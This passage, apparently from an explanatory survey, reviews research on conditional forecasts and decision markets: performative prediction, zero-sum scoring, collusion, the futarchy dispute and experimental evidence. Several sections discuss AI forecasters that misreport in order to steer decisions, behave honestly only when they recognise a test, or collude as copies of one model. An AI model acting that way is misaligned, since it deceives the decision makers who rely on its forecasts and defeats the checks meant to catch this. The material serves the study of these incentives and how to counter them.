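The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the case for safety depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies and would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users to cause serious harm. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They give this number only for a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

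This argument offers little protection against the lie about A, because that lie is only one wrong number. Even a large pattern of errors could come from a single habit, such as understating the prospects of anything hard to predict, rather than from thousands of separate coincidences. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors may be less rare if the harmful errors hardly affect the training loss, and that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. For a single decision, the protection comes from the training rules.

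The paper gives those rules as requirements but doesn't yet supply a finished algorithm for preparing the data, and it reports no experiments. Its arguments for accuracy apply in the limit of enough data and computation.

### When several answers would come true

Even a predictor with no stake in the outcome may have to choose between self-fulfilling answers. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. Announcing a probability of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make it correct. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to a separate program with explicit, audited criteria. The program might select the answer with less risk of harm. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to exploit any such freedom to choose, and proposes that the predictor use a rule fixed in advance to report a set of probabilities.

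Write f(C) for the probability of success if the oracle announces the set C, and f(∅) for the probability if it declines to answer. A reader who receives a set may settle on any part of it and act on that part. Heitzig therefore requires

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result from readers adopting some part of it. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists, and the oracle reports it. To find it, the oracle starts with f(∅), adds the probability that would result from announcing each set it can form from the values so far, and repeats. Sometimes it must also add the limits of these values.

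For simple questions, Heitzig restricts the answers to intervals. Under a mild assumption about how people react, the interval runs from the probability if the oracle says nothing to the value a single forecast would settle at if it were repeatedly revised to account for people's reactions. Suppose the startup has a 0.5 chance if the oracle says nothing, but a forecast of 0.5 would put off some investors. Each revised forecast is lower than the last, until they settle at 0.1. The oracle then reports the interval from 0.1 to 0.5. This leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, which would also come true if forecast. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling value, but here it would cover everything from 0.1 to 0.9, which tells the founder very little.

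Conditional forecasts mostly avoid the need for sets. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of action, then once the action is fixed, f is the same for every announcement and the set shrinks to one number. The oracle would report 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B. The width of the set reflects the forecast's influence, not how good the oracle's evidence is, so an action that nobody has tried can still get a single, badly mistaken number.

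Where the forecast does have other influence, the method needs many more forecasts that nobody can check. The oracle needs estimates of how people would react to sets that it will never announce, and Heitzig assumes it has them.

### Selecting for accuracy without creating a pursuit of it

Hudson has no objection in principle to a system that has beliefs but no goals, but doubts that anyone knows how to produce one or whether doing so is possible. Any process that selects systems for a desirable property also selects agents that imitate it. If developers keep the most accurate predictors, some of these may be accurate because they pursue accuracy, and those would use their forecasts to influence outcomes when they could. Hudson therefore prefers to assume that the forecaster is an agent and give it an objective that is safe to pursue.

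Bengio and colleagues can reply that selection on fixed data gives such an agent no advantage over a system that merely reports its beliefs, since there is no decision to influence. The agent also needs extra machinery to work out when steering would raise its score. Hubinger and colleagues' point about simplicity is another reason to expect the plain predictor. But pursuing a high score is also a simple goal, and if both kinds of system score equally well on fixed data, training will not select against the one that would later steer. The disagreement therefore depends on how common each kind is among models that fit the data, which nobody has measured.

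Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors among models with similar training losses. This search could refute the claim that such predictors are rare by finding many, but it could not establish the claim by finding none. To test for steering, a developer could ask for the same forecasts twice, once when they will determine the action and once when a coin toss has already determined it. A predictor with no stake in the decision should report 0.5 for A both times. One that lowers its forecast for A only when its forecasts matter has revealed a stake, though a capable system might recognise the test and report 0.5 until the decision was real.

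## Forecasters with different information or a common interest

The proof that a zero-sum contest removes the reward for steering relies on Hudson's assumption that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose instead that one forecaster knows that action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.25, while the other knows nothing and reports 0.5 for both. The decision maker averages the reports and takes the action with the higher average.

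| Informed forecaster's report | Average for A | Average for B | Action taken | Informed forecaster's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for A, 0.25 for B | 0.5 | 0.375 | A | 0 |
| 0.2 for A, 0.25 for B | 0.35 | 0.375 | B | 0.0625 |

The informed forecaster again gains by steering the decision, and gains exactly as much as a lone forecaster did. The ignorant rival reports 0.5, which is off by a half whether the action succeeds or fails, so its Brier score is always −0.25. Subtracting this constant from the informed forecaster's score doesn't change its incentives.

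More generally, an honest forecaster who knows the true probabilities earns more on average the further the rival's forecast is from the truth, so it wants the decision maker to take the action that the rival forecasts least accurately. This is sometimes harmless. For example, if the rival reported 0.9 for A and 0.25 for B, the informed forecaster would want A.

The optimistic rule prevents the lie in the table from working, because it still uses the rival's 0.5 for A. But it also uses the rival's 0.5 for B, so the two actions look equally good and the tie-breaking rule decides between them. Following one forecaster at random still leaves an incentive to lie. If ties go to A, the informed forecaster can report about 0.375 for both actions, with B slightly higher, and expect to gain about 0.016.

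### What the choice reveals

Private information can distort a report even when the forecaster isn't trying to influence the decision. Suppose A's chance of success is either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability, and only the second forecaster knows which. Everyone knows that B's chance is 0.5. The first forecaster's honest forecast for A is 0.5. The decision maker averages this with the second forecaster's honest report, gets 0.65 or 0.35, and so takes A only when its chance is 0.8. The first forecaster loses 0.09 each time A is taken. By reporting 0.79 for A, it could avoid almost all of this loss without changing any decision.

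The first forecaster does best by reporting A's chance of success given that the decision maker takes A, and that chance depends on what the other forecasters know. Hudson spent much of the project looking for a scoring rule and a decision rule that would keep forecasters honest despite private information, but came to doubt that such a pair exists.

Hudson conjectures that repeated forecasts might work instead. If the forecasters start from the same prior, receive private signals and keep publishing revised forecasts, some scheme might lead them all to the beliefs they would hold if they pooled their information. The conjecture is inspired by Aumann's agreement theorem, under which people with a common prior can't knowingly disagree about a probability.

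Forecasters may bluff in the early rounds. Suppose the ignorant forecaster copies whatever the informed one publishes. The informed one can first announce 0.2 for A, wait for the other to copy it, and then switch to 0.5 in the last round for an expected gain of 0.09. An ignorant forecaster who expects this will stop copying, and the information won't spread.

The conjecture also seems too broad as stated. Suppose A succeeds exactly when two coins match, and each forecaster has seen one coin. Both honestly report 0.5 for A whatever they saw. They agree at once and learn nothing from each other, although together they know whether A will succeed.

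### Two copies of one model

With AI systems, developers can give both forecasters the same information by running two copies of one model. Whether this restores honesty depends on how each copy reasons about the other. If a copy treats the other's report as fixed, the zero-sum theorem applies, and the copy can gain by correcting any error they share. Philosophers call this reasoning causal decision theory because it counts only the effects of one's own choice.

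A copy might instead reason that the other will report whatever it reports. Two identical reports always earn zero, so this copy has no incentive to be honest or to lie, and even the slightest outside interest in the decision would determine its report. Hudson considers it an open problem to make models follow causal decision theory and keep following it.

Developers face a version of the same choice when they write the training code. If training treats the rival's forecast as fixed, it moves a report r for the chosen action towards the true probability p at a rate of 2(p − r). If it instead updates the shared parameters through both forecasts at once, the two updates cancel and the model learns nothing.

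Two separately trained models of similar ability might also have similar enough beliefs. Suppose one model knows the true probabilities and its rival is wrong only about B, for which it reports 0.3. Under averaging, the first model can report 0 for A, make the decision maker choose B instead, and gain 0.0025. But if the decision maker takes A anyway, the model loses 0.25, so a 1% chance of that outcome cancels the gain. Hudson thinks using separately trained models might serve as a stopgap, but doesn't expect it to work for sufficiently powerful models, which would be better at finding their rivals' errors.

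One reader of Hudson's early work suggested giving two copies of a model slightly different inputs, such as by randomly changing ten of the thousand film ratings that a recommendation model reads. Neither copy would then have a predictable advantage. Hudson replied that small changes in the input can cause sudden jumps in the output, and that a model expecting such jumps might distort its forecasts to allow for them.

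### Forecasters who cooperate

In a contest between two forecasters, the payments add up to zero, so they can't both profit from the score by working together, but they can still cooperate for other reasons. Suppose both own shares in the company that supplies B, and they agree to report 0.2 for A. Under the optimistic rule, the decision maker takes B and both scores are zero. Either forecaster could break the agreement by reporting 0.5 for A, which would earn 0.09 but lose the benefit from B. The agreement holds if having B chosen is worth more than 0.09 to each.

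The decision maker can multiply all the payments by ten, which raises the reward for breaking the agreement to 0.9. Another option is to add a third forecaster who has the same information as the other two but owns no shares. If this forecaster reports 0.5 for A, the decision maker takes A, and in expectation the third forecaster earns 0.09 while the other two lose 0.045 each.

These defences are weaker against copies of one model. The copies share whatever goals training gave them, and if each expects the other to act as it does, neither will consider deviating from collusion alone. So the similarity that gives them equal information also makes them more likely to collude.

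Another reader argued that training would remove most collusion. Models that regularly did badly on the training objective would be corrected unless they interfered with the learning process, for example by never trying behaviour that would score higher. On this view, collusion could survive only if it was rare or came in a short burst.

That is reasonable for mistakes that training can detect, but this one is hard to detect. Two copies that both report 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B both score zero, as two honest copies would, and their forecast for the chosen action is accurate. The missing 0.09 shows up in training only if one copy tries reporting a higher number for A. A model that colludes once in ten thousand decisions could still do so on a very important one.

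Collusion can also defeat a scheme that pays a recommender by results and a separate predictor for accuracy. If they share their earnings, together they receive the Brier score plus a success bonus. This combined payment reliably prevents steering only if the bonus is at least one point. With a bonus of only 0.2, switching from A to B would lower the recommender's pay by 0.05 but raise the predictor's by 0.0625, so the pair would gain by switching.

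### An honest forecast that misleads

Even honest forecasts can mislead if the decision maker knows more than the forecasters. Suppose a project's chance of success is either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability. The decision maker privately inspects the project to learn which, and goes ahead only if the chance is 0.8. Forecasters who haven't seen the result should say that the project has a 0.8 chance of success if the decision maker takes it, because it goes ahead only in the good case. If the decision maker took it regardless of the inspection, it would succeed half the time.

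Suppose the alternative is a safe option with a 0.6 chance of success. If the decision maker sees the forecast of 0.8, skips the inspection and takes the project, the chance of success falls to 0.5. Inspecting first, and taking the safe option if the inspection goes badly, gives a 0.7 chance. The forecast of 0.8 is correct for projects the decision maker accepts, but whether to inspect depends on how accepting a project affects the chance of success.

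This is a hidden common cause, as in the earlier example of the ministers' hospital figures. The blogger Anders_H applied the point to decision markets in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), which gives an example of a society that makes the wrong choice by following such markets.

### The futarchy dispute

Futarchy is Hanson's name for government by decision market, in which voters choose the goals and markets choose the policies. In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the selection problem defeats futarchy. Suppose Tesla's board consults a market on whether to fire Elon Musk. Traders think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but they have heard that the chair of the board may hate Musk enough to damage the company, and a firing would be evidence that the rumour is true. The share price conditional on a firing could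 then be low even though firing him would raise the price.

Letting the market make the decision, the usual way to stop anyone's hidden motives from mattering, can still produce prices that rank the options wrongly. Dynomight showed this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays a dollar per share if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other. If traders expect someone to discover coin B's nature before the market closes, a share in B is worth almost a dollar, because it pays out if B always lands heads and is refunded if B always lands tails. B therefore trades above A, although A is slightly more likely to land heads.

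Dynomight also argued that no change to the payouts would fix this as long as the organiser refunds bets on the rejected option. In the example of the inspected project, one trader might believe that the chance of success is either 0.8 or 0.2, and another that it is either 0.8 or 0.4, with equal odds in each case. Both expect the project to go ahead only if the chance turns out to be 0.8, so they value any given payout equally and make the same bid. But without an inspection, the first trader would put the chance of success at 0.5 and the second at 0.6.

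Nate Soares objected in the comments that the coin argument leaves out the trader who tips the decision. Someone who pushes B above 60 cents without new information causes the flip and then holds shares worth 59 cents. Prices for options that look unlikely to win may be too high, but on this view the market should still choose the best option. Dynomight granted that a trader who knows they are last should bid their true belief. But if only the last bids are honest, traders have a reason to wait, which leaves the market little time to combine what they know.

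Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agreed that the coin prices are biased. He argued that the bias arises when new information appears after traders set prices and the decision then follows that information. When Bolton Bailey ran the coin market on the forecasting site Manifold and arranged to reveal B's nature a day before the close, B rose to about 90%, but the prices were right by the close.

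Dynomight then described a version where the bias lasts until the close. Each day, the market is as likely to end as B's nature is to be revealed, and most days neither happens. Under the refund rule, a fair price for B is about 0.74 until one of the two events occurs. If the market ends first, the organiser flips B instead of A. Here that lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the reduction can be larger. If B had only a 45% chance of being the heads coin, its price would still be about 0.62, enough to beat A. Soares's objection fails in this case because the trader who tips the decision can expect gains when B is revealed to be the heads coin before the close to offset the expected loss when the market ends first.

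Hanson proposes preventing this order of events by letting people with inside information trade and having the decision maker announce, shortly beforehand, that a decision is coming. If the right moment to decide is uncertain, a market before each possible decision can include waiting as an option. With the original coins, a decision maker who was sure to learn B's nature would succeed 83.6% of the time by waiting, so this market should favour waiting.

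In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson gives an example in which the market advises a board to keep a chief executive it should dismiss. He built it as a worst case, and finds that the bias reverses the advice in few of the other cases he plots. He also suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the proposals that the market would accept, which does less harm than adopting bad proposals at random. Traders would then need a separate price for what happens after a random rejection. If one price covered all rejections, the random ones would do little to reduce the bias, because they would make up fewer than one in twenty rejections when the market accepts half of all proposals.

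The later essay *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* claims that the bias persists even if the market alone decides. Its example is a proposal to waste half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square. If traders believe that a market approves such projects only when the economy is strong, approval becomes a sign of good times. Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, welfare is 1 in good times and 0.5 in bad ones, and the statue lowers welfare by 0.05. If the market approves the statue in 80% of good times and 20% of bad ones, expected welfare is 0.85 given approval and 0.6 given rejection, so the market approves a harmful project. By the essay's formula, deciding 5% of cases by coin toss would shrink this gap only from 0.25 to 0.235.

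The essay's weak point seems to be that it assumes the link between approval and good times instead of deriving it from how people trade. Suppose no more news is coming, and everyone knows that good and bad times are equally likely. Rejection is then worth 0.75 and approval 0.70. A trader with enough money can sell approval shares from 0.85 down to 0.74 and buy rejection shares from 0.6 up to 0.75. The market then rejects the statue, and the trader holds shares worth 0.75 that mostly cost less. The superstition is safer when traders hold scattered private information and can't see the final price, because they can then learn something from approval.

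The essay also criticises markets that only advise officials and pay out only on rare random decisions. Suppose 1% of decisions are random and officials follow the higher price in 80% of the rest. A bad contractor can then spend heavily to keep its price high, because its bets have only a 0.5% chance of counting. By the essay's calculation, it could afford to risk about 160 times the value of the contract. This assumes that the payments stay the same size. If the organiser divides them by 0.005, as in the lottery, the contractor can afford to risk only about 0.8 times the contract's value, though someone has to guarantee very large payments.

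Both sides agree that a conditional price can differ from the effect of a policy, but they disagree about how often this matters. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the Manifold newsletter, compares the coin example to gerrymandering, a real abuse that careful design can limit. It calls the example artificial, partly because the crucial information arrives just before the market closes. Yet decision makers often learn something important between asking for advice and acting on it. Hanson's precautions suit a board that votes on a fixed date, but they are much harder to apply to a minister who forms a private impression over several months and can act at any time. Despite criticizing conditional markets, Dynomight wants more of them and recommends treating their prices like observational statistics.

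### How the other remedies cope

If the decision maker chooses the action by lottery, scores each forecaster separately, and divides each score by the probability of choosing that action, other people's ignorance no longer matters. The informed forecaster in the opening example then gains nothing by steering the decision, whatever its rival reports. As with the ministers' hospital figures, the division also corrects for the private inspection, as long as the decision maker sometimes goes ahead after a bad result. If the decision maker takes the project 90% of the time after a favourable inspection and 10% of the time after an unfavourable one, 74% of the projects taken will succeed, but with the division the best report is 0.5, the chance of success if the decision maker ignored the inspection.

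Paying a single recommender a share of the results also works whatever others believe, but with several experts the decision maker must choose whom to follow. Oesterheld describes an auction for the right to decide, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid and receives the utility obtained. If one expert believes that A has a 0.5 chance of success and another gives no action more than a 0.3 chance, the first wins and expects a profit of 0.2. An expert who wrongly believes that B has a 0.9 chance, when its true chance is 0.25, would outbid them both and pay 0.5. That expert would lose 0.25 on average, but only after the decision maker has taken B.

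Splitting the roles between a recommender and a predictor doesn't combine what the two know. Suppose the recommender thinks A has a 0.5 chance of success, while the predictor knows that A's chance is 0.3 and B's is 0.6. The decision maker hears a recommendation of A and a forecast of 0.3, but doesn't learn that B has a better chance. The low forecast is a useful warning, but a decision maker who rejects A because of it gives the predictor influence over the choice and a reason to steer it.

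### Finding out who knows more

Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, asks whether a decision maker can learn from experience which of two disagreeing experts to trust when one acts and the other only recommends. In the main example, a government chooses a policy in each period and the opposition names the one it would have chosen. The public sees both choices, but only the result of the government's. One party knows everything the other knows and more, and the public wants to find out which party that is. Both parties care only about being judged the better informed.

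Babichenko studies tests that score each period and pick the winner by the average score. If the government and the opposition choose policies at the same time, one such test always identifies the better-informed party in the long run. When there are two policies, this test adds the value of the result, which is always positive, to the government's score if the opposition named the same policy and subtracts it if the opposition didn't. A tie goes to the government.

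Suppose the government expects the policies to be worth w₁ and w₂. If it picks the first with probability w₂/(w₁ + w₂), its expected score is zero whatever the opposition does, so a better-informed government can always secure a tie. A better-informed opposition sometimes knows that the true values differ from the government's estimates. It can then name the policy that makes the government's expected score negative, so it wins in the long run.

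However, the test gives the government a reason to choose worse policies. If everyone knows that one policy is worth 9 and the other 1, the government chooses the better one only 10% of the time, because the opposition can exploit a more predictable choice. Average welfare is then 1.8 instead of 9. Babichenko proved that with two policies, no scoring test that identifies the better-informed party can guarantee more than half of the achievable welfare, and choosing a policy by coin toss guarantees that much. Tests outside this class can do much better if the public accepts some chance of picking the wrong party.

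The test also takes a long time. In a version with a fixed number of periods T, the government wins if its total score is at least −T^(3/4). An opposition with an average advantage of 0.1 per period needs more than 10,000 periods for its expected lead to exceed T^(3/4).

If one party chooses after seeing the other's choice, no scoring test works in general. An opposition may know that the government was wrong to reject a risky project, but it can't prove this because nobody will see how the project would have turned out. A test can work, however, when each decision is between a safe option and a risky project and the opposition gives its advice first. The score is zero if the government chooses the safe option. If it takes the project, the score measures how much worse the opposition's advice was than the alternative.

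A better-informed government wins this test by taking the project whenever it knows the opposition's advice is wrong, and choosing the safe option otherwise. It therefore takes bad projects that the opposition recommended, to expose the mistake, and turns down good projects that the opposition rightly recommended.

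## What simulations, laboratory markets and real decision markets show

The arguments so far concern what a forecaster could gain by lying, but a real forecaster may not notice the opportunity or may think it too risky. The evidence on how forecasters behave comes partly from small neural networks, whose designers know the true probabilities, and partly from people, who usually forecast events whose true probabilities nobody knows.

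Finding out whether forecasters lie about rejected actions requires checking those forecasts too. In a laboratory, the experimenter can set the true probabilities and compare the forecasts with them. Elsewhere, the decision maker has to take more than a handful of rejected actions, chosen at random. Suppose forecasters report a 0.2 chance of success for many actions that really have a 0.5 chance. The decision maker tries 20 of them and suspects a lie if eight or more succeed. This test catches the lie about 87% of the time and wrongly accuses honest forecasters about 3% of the time. Smaller lies take far more trials to detect.

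### Networks trained to steer

Hudson tested the zero-sum contest in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A neural network with random weights determined the true probability of each outcome, given an action and eight numbers describing the situation. The decision maker had randomly generated preferences and judged each action by its most favourable forecast. It chose by softmax, a rule that gives every action some probability but makes an action exponentially more likely as its expected utility rises.

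Hudson trained a second network to forecast the outcomes, rewarding it with the logarithmic score on the action taken. The training also accounted for how changing the forecasts would change the decision maker's choice. Ordinary training leaves out that effect, but Hudson included it as the simplest way to produce a forecaster that steers the decision.

Hudson compared this network with two that trained under a zero-sum score. One competed against an exact copy of itself, and training treated the copy's forecasts as fixed. The other used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to produce two slightly different sets of forecasts from the same model. Training then updated each set in turn while holding the other fixed. Hudson applied dropout to all the networks so that dropout couldn't explain the differences between them.

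The network without a rival became the most accurate at forecasting the actions that the decision maker took. Its accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and from that point the decision maker's utility stopped improving. Under both zero-sum scores, accuracy improved on both measures and utility kept rising. Hudson reports that the differences between either zero-sum version and the network without a rival are statistically significant.

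The running example shows the same pattern. Suppose the decision maker takes A with probability

1/(1 + e^(−10(r_A − r_B))),

which is a softmax choice between two actions. A forecaster starts from honest reports and keeps adjusting them in whatever direction raises its expected Brier score. The table shows where it starts and where it ends.

| | Honest reports | Reports at the end |
|---|---|---|
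| Forecast for A | 0.5 | 0 |
| Forecast for B | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Chance that A is taken | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Expected Brier score on the action taken | −0.245 | −0.204 |
| Average expected Brier score over both actions | −0.219 | −0.346 |
| Chance of success | 0.48 | 0.26 |

The forecast for A falls faster as it gets lower. Once it has fallen to 0.2, the forecaster expects a score of −0.34 if the decision maker takes A, instead of −0.25, and so has even more to gain from B. The decision maker also takes A less often, which weakens the forecaster's incentive to move the forecast back towards the truth. Hudson describes this compounding in the larger experiment.

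The harm depends on how sharply the decision maker responds to the forecasts. When the formula uses 2 instead of 10, the forecaster settles on forecasts of about 0.475 for A and 0.287 for B, and the chance of success drops only from 0.406 to 0.398.

A rival stops the slide by changing what the forecaster gains from a different decision. Write φ_a for the probability that the decision maker takes action a, S_a for the forecaster's expected score on that action and R_a for the rival's. The forecaster's expected payment is the sum of φ_a(S_a − R_a) over all the actions. When the forecaster changes one of its numbers slightly, the payment changes at the rate

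Σ φ_a S_a′ + Σ φ_a′(S_a − R_a),

where the dashes mark rates of change. The first sum rewards accuracy. The second is the gain from altering the decision, and it is zero when the rival makes identical forecasts. Competing against an exact copy therefore comes to the same thing as ordinary training, which ignores the effect on the decision.

### Removing a habit already learned

In a second experiment, Hudson took networks that had already learned to steer the decision maker's choice and tried to train them to stop. The experiment compared the two zero-sum scores with a simpler remedy, which was to remove the part of the training that acted through that choice. Hudson likens this remedy to training only on historical data.

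Competing against an exact copy worked about as well as the plainer remedy, as the formula above suggests. The version with two different forecasts removed steering faster, reached higher accuracy and brought the decision maker more utility. Its advantage was statistically significant over the plainer remedy but not over the exact copy. The paper's introduction credits zero-sum training in general with this faster improvement, but only the version with two different forecasts showed it.

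Hudson has offered two guesses at the reason. In the 2024 version, he suggests that the decision maker tried a wider range of actions during training. In the 2025 version, he suggests that small differences between the forecasts give the more accurate forecaster a reason to want the neglected action taken. The formula makes the second guess plausible. Suppose the two forecasts for A are 0.3 and 0.2, the truth is 0.5, and the two forecasts for B are equally accurate. The errors for A are then 0.2 and 0.3, so the forecaster who reports 0.3 expects to gain 0.3² − 0.2² = 0.05 whenever the decision maker takes A. That forecaster should therefore raise its forecast to make A more likely to be taken, which also brings the forecast closer to the truth. The other forecaster can't influence the choice by slightly changing its lower forecast, because the decision maker goes by the more favourable one.

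Exaggeration corrects itself in the same way. If the truth for B is 0.25 and the forecasts are 0.45 and 0.35, the decision maker uses 0.45. The forecaster who reported 0.45 expects to lose 0.03 whenever B is taken, so has a reason to lower the forecast.

Hudson tried several changes to the set-up, and none made a major difference to the results: averaging the forecasts instead of taking the most favourable, replacing the logarithmic score with the Brier score, adding more forecasters, training the network on historical data first, and allowing only actions with above-median expected utility.

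### What a built-in tendency can't show

Hudson's networks steered the decision because their training gave them the information they needed to do so. The experiments show that a forecaster that follows the incentive to steer does real damage, and that subtracting a rival's score removes that incentive. They don't show how often a forecaster would learn to steer under ordinary training, which is the more disputed question.

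These results also give little reason to prefer competition to the simpler remedy. A developer who trains by gradient descent can leave the decision maker's response out of the gradient calculation, and in the toy world this worked about as well as having the model compete against an exact copy of itself. Hudson's argument for competition depends on the other ways a model could come to steer decisions, such as by searching over possible forecasts or by behaving differently once its forecasts matter. Testing that argument would require producing steering in one of those ways and then checking whether competition removed it.

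Softmax also makes the problem easier than the max rule does. Every action has some chance of being taken, so the forecaster can be penalized for an error about an unattractive action. The check that excluded actions with below-median utility comes closer to the max rule, since nothing directly corrected the forecasts for the excluded actions, but the decision maker still chose at random among several actions.

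In this world the better actions also tended to have more predictable outcomes. Hudson uses this to explain why the zero-sum networks scored slightly better on the actions taken than on actions in general. Under these conditions, a forecaster that prefers predictable actions will sometimes steer the decision maker towards a good one. Steering would presumably have done more harm in a world like the running example, where the better action is harder to predict.

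Hudson seems too generous in taking the runs with dropout as evidence that forecasters with different information remain honest. Two passes through one network differ by chance, and neither is predictably better informed about a particular action. The informed forecaster in the earlier example profited because it knew where its ignorant rival would be wrong. The experiments also cannot show whether two capable copies would collude, because the training held each rival's forecasts fixed, which ruled out the reasoning that leads copies to collude.

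Hudson says the work shows that honest conditional forecasts are possible "both theoretically and practically", but also asks for tests in more complex environments, preferably with real data. The evidence from this work does not yet show that such forecasts are possible in practice.

### Estimating scores from a few decisions

Boeken and colleagues used a simulation with no learning in it to test how well a decision maker could tell a good forecast from a bad one after a limited number of decisions. They compared their correction for difficulty with the lottery method, which divides each score by the probability of the action taken.

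Boeken and colleagues simulated many sets of between 2 and 46 decisions, using the true probabilities from the running example, and scored two forecasters on each set. One forecaster reported the truth, and the other reported 0.7 for A and 0.45 for B. The decision maker chose between A and B by coin toss a third of the time and otherwise followed the threshold rule, which takes B only if the forecast for A is at most 0.4 and the forecast for B is at least 0.4.

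Every method converged on the right answer given enough decisions. With few decisions, the corrected formula was right on average, but simpler versions that plugged observed frequencies into the definitions were biased. For the lottery's method, the bias comes from actions that are never taken. The decision maker takes B with probability one sixth, so ten decisions include no B about 16% of the time, and the forecast for B then adds nothing to the penalty. An honest forecaster's penalty should average 0.4375, but if the decision maker divides by observed frequencies, it averages about 0.30 over two decisions and 0.41 over ten. Dividing by the known probability of one sixth would remove the bias, which is another reason to draw actions from a lottery with stated odds.

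An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. The bad forecaster is off by 0.2 on both actions, so its true penalty under the corrected formula is 0.04. After ten outcomes of A, an honest forecaster's estimated penalty has a standard deviation of about 0.037, nearly as large as the 0.04 difference the decision maker is trying to detect. In about 32% of sets of ten decisions, B occurs exactly once. One outcome is too few for the formula, so anyone using it needs a rule for such cases.

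The comparison doesn't cover steering, because both forecasters lead the threshold rule to A and the decision maker takes each action equally often whichever forecaster it uses. The profitable lie under this rule is to report 0.4 for both actions, which gets B taken most of the time. The true penalty for this lie under the corrected formula is about 0.02, so it would be harder to detect than the forecast that Boeken and colleagues tested.

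### Traders in the laboratory

People do seem to exploit the incentive when they trade alone. Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, studied markets in which a decision maker reads the final prices and then carries out only some of the possible decisions. They found manipulation only when a trader was alone, could move the prices far enough, and knew that the prices would certainly or very likely determine the decision. The presence of another trader made manipulation risky, and it disappeared.

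This is the most direct evidence that people will misreport to influence which action is taken. The lone trader was in the same position as a single forecaster under the max rule, and behaved as Othman and Sandholm's theory predicts. An adviser or AI system is also in that position when the decision maker consults no one else.

The effect of a second trader is more surprising. Understating the better action is risky when someone else may trade later, but overstating the worse one just enough to get it taken, as in Othman and Sandholm's market example, is much safer. Participants may have missed such opportunities, or may not have trusted the others to leave the price alone. Professional traders with money at stake would have more time to find them, and so would a system that learns over millions of rounds. The result is therefore reassuring about occasional markets among ordinary traders,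 but less so about markets with professionals or learning systems.

Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) ran an experiment in which managers could base a decision on prices in a market where some traders might want to influence the managers. When manipulators were present, the managers made too little use of the information in the prices. Suspicion alone had a similar effect, and led to worse policies even when nobody was manipulating the market.

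The experiment provides no direct evidence about forecasts for rejected actions, but it is relevant to the remedies. A manager who quietly discounts a price that looks too good isn't following the announced rule. Forecasters who expect this may misreport, as they did for the committee that dismissed high forecasts as hype, so distrust can cause some of the dishonesty the manager was worried about.

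### A market that chose which studies to repeat

One real decision market followed the theory's advice to test some unselected options at random. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024), researchers bet on whether 41 published social science experiments would give the same result if repeated. The organisers included Yiling Chen and Thomas Pfeiffer, who had both worked on the theory of decision markets.

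Over two weeks in November 2021, 162 researchers and doctoral students made 4,412 trades. Each started with 100 tokens, worth 50 dollars in total. They knew that the organisers would repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices and the 12 with the lowest, plus two drawn at random from the 17 in between. A study counted as replicated if the new experiment found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. The new experiments had on average 3.5 times as many participants as the originals.

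A winning share paid one token if the study was one of the 24 extreme ones. It paid 8.5 tokens if the study was one of the two chosen at random, because each middle study had a 2 in 17 chance of selection. This is the lottery that Wang and Pfeiffer proposed, applied to shares. If a trader thought a study had a 0.6 chance of replicating, a share in it was worth 0.6 tokens on average in either group, so the trader had no reason to try to move the study from one group to the other. But a share in a middle study was much riskier, because it would become worthless about 93% of the time.

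| Group | Studies repeated | Average final price | Successful replications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest prices | 12 | 0.87 | 10 |
| Drawn at random from the middle | 2 | about 0.63 | 0 |
| Lowest prices | 12 | 0.30 | 4 |

The highest and lowest prices both predicted the results well. Across all the studies, the correlation between prices and results was 0.505. Holzmeister and colleagues call this suggestive because the p-value of 0.008 was above the 0.005 threshold they had set in advance. They had expected a stronger correlation because most of the studies they repeated were those with the highest or lowest prices.

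Only the two randomly chosen studies directly test honesty about rejected options, and both failed to replicate. If the prices were right, the chance of both failing was at most about one in seven. Two cases are too few to conclude much from, and the other 15 studies in the middle were never repeated.

Before trading began, the traders had estimated each study's chance of replicating in a survey that neither paid for accuracy nor influenced which studies were selected. Across all 41 studies, including those nobody repeated, the average survey answers had a correlation of 0.90 with the final prices. Large-scale manipulation would probably have lowered that correlation, so the survey gives some indirect evidence against it. But the organisers had designed the payments to remove the reward for manipulation, and they ran no second market without the random draw. The study therefore can't show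 whether the draw kept the traders honest or whether they would have been honest anyway.

The survey was also nearly as accurate as the market. Its average Brier score was 0.202 (lower is better), compared with 0.188 for the market and 0.25 for answering 0.5 every time. The difference between the survey and market scores wasn't statistically significant, although the market's errors were somewhat smaller on average. Holzmeister and colleagues suggest that a simple poll may be a practical substitute. That makes sense for researchers with no obvious stake in which studies get repeated, but the result would be a poor guide to polling division heads about their own projects.

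Random selection was easy to accept here because repeating an unpromising study does no harm and provides information. The organisers also kept the multiplier small by drawing two studies out of 17. If they had repeated only the 12 lowest-priced studies and one of the other 29 at random, a winning share in the randomly chosen study would have had to pay 29 tokens.

### Grants awarded by a market

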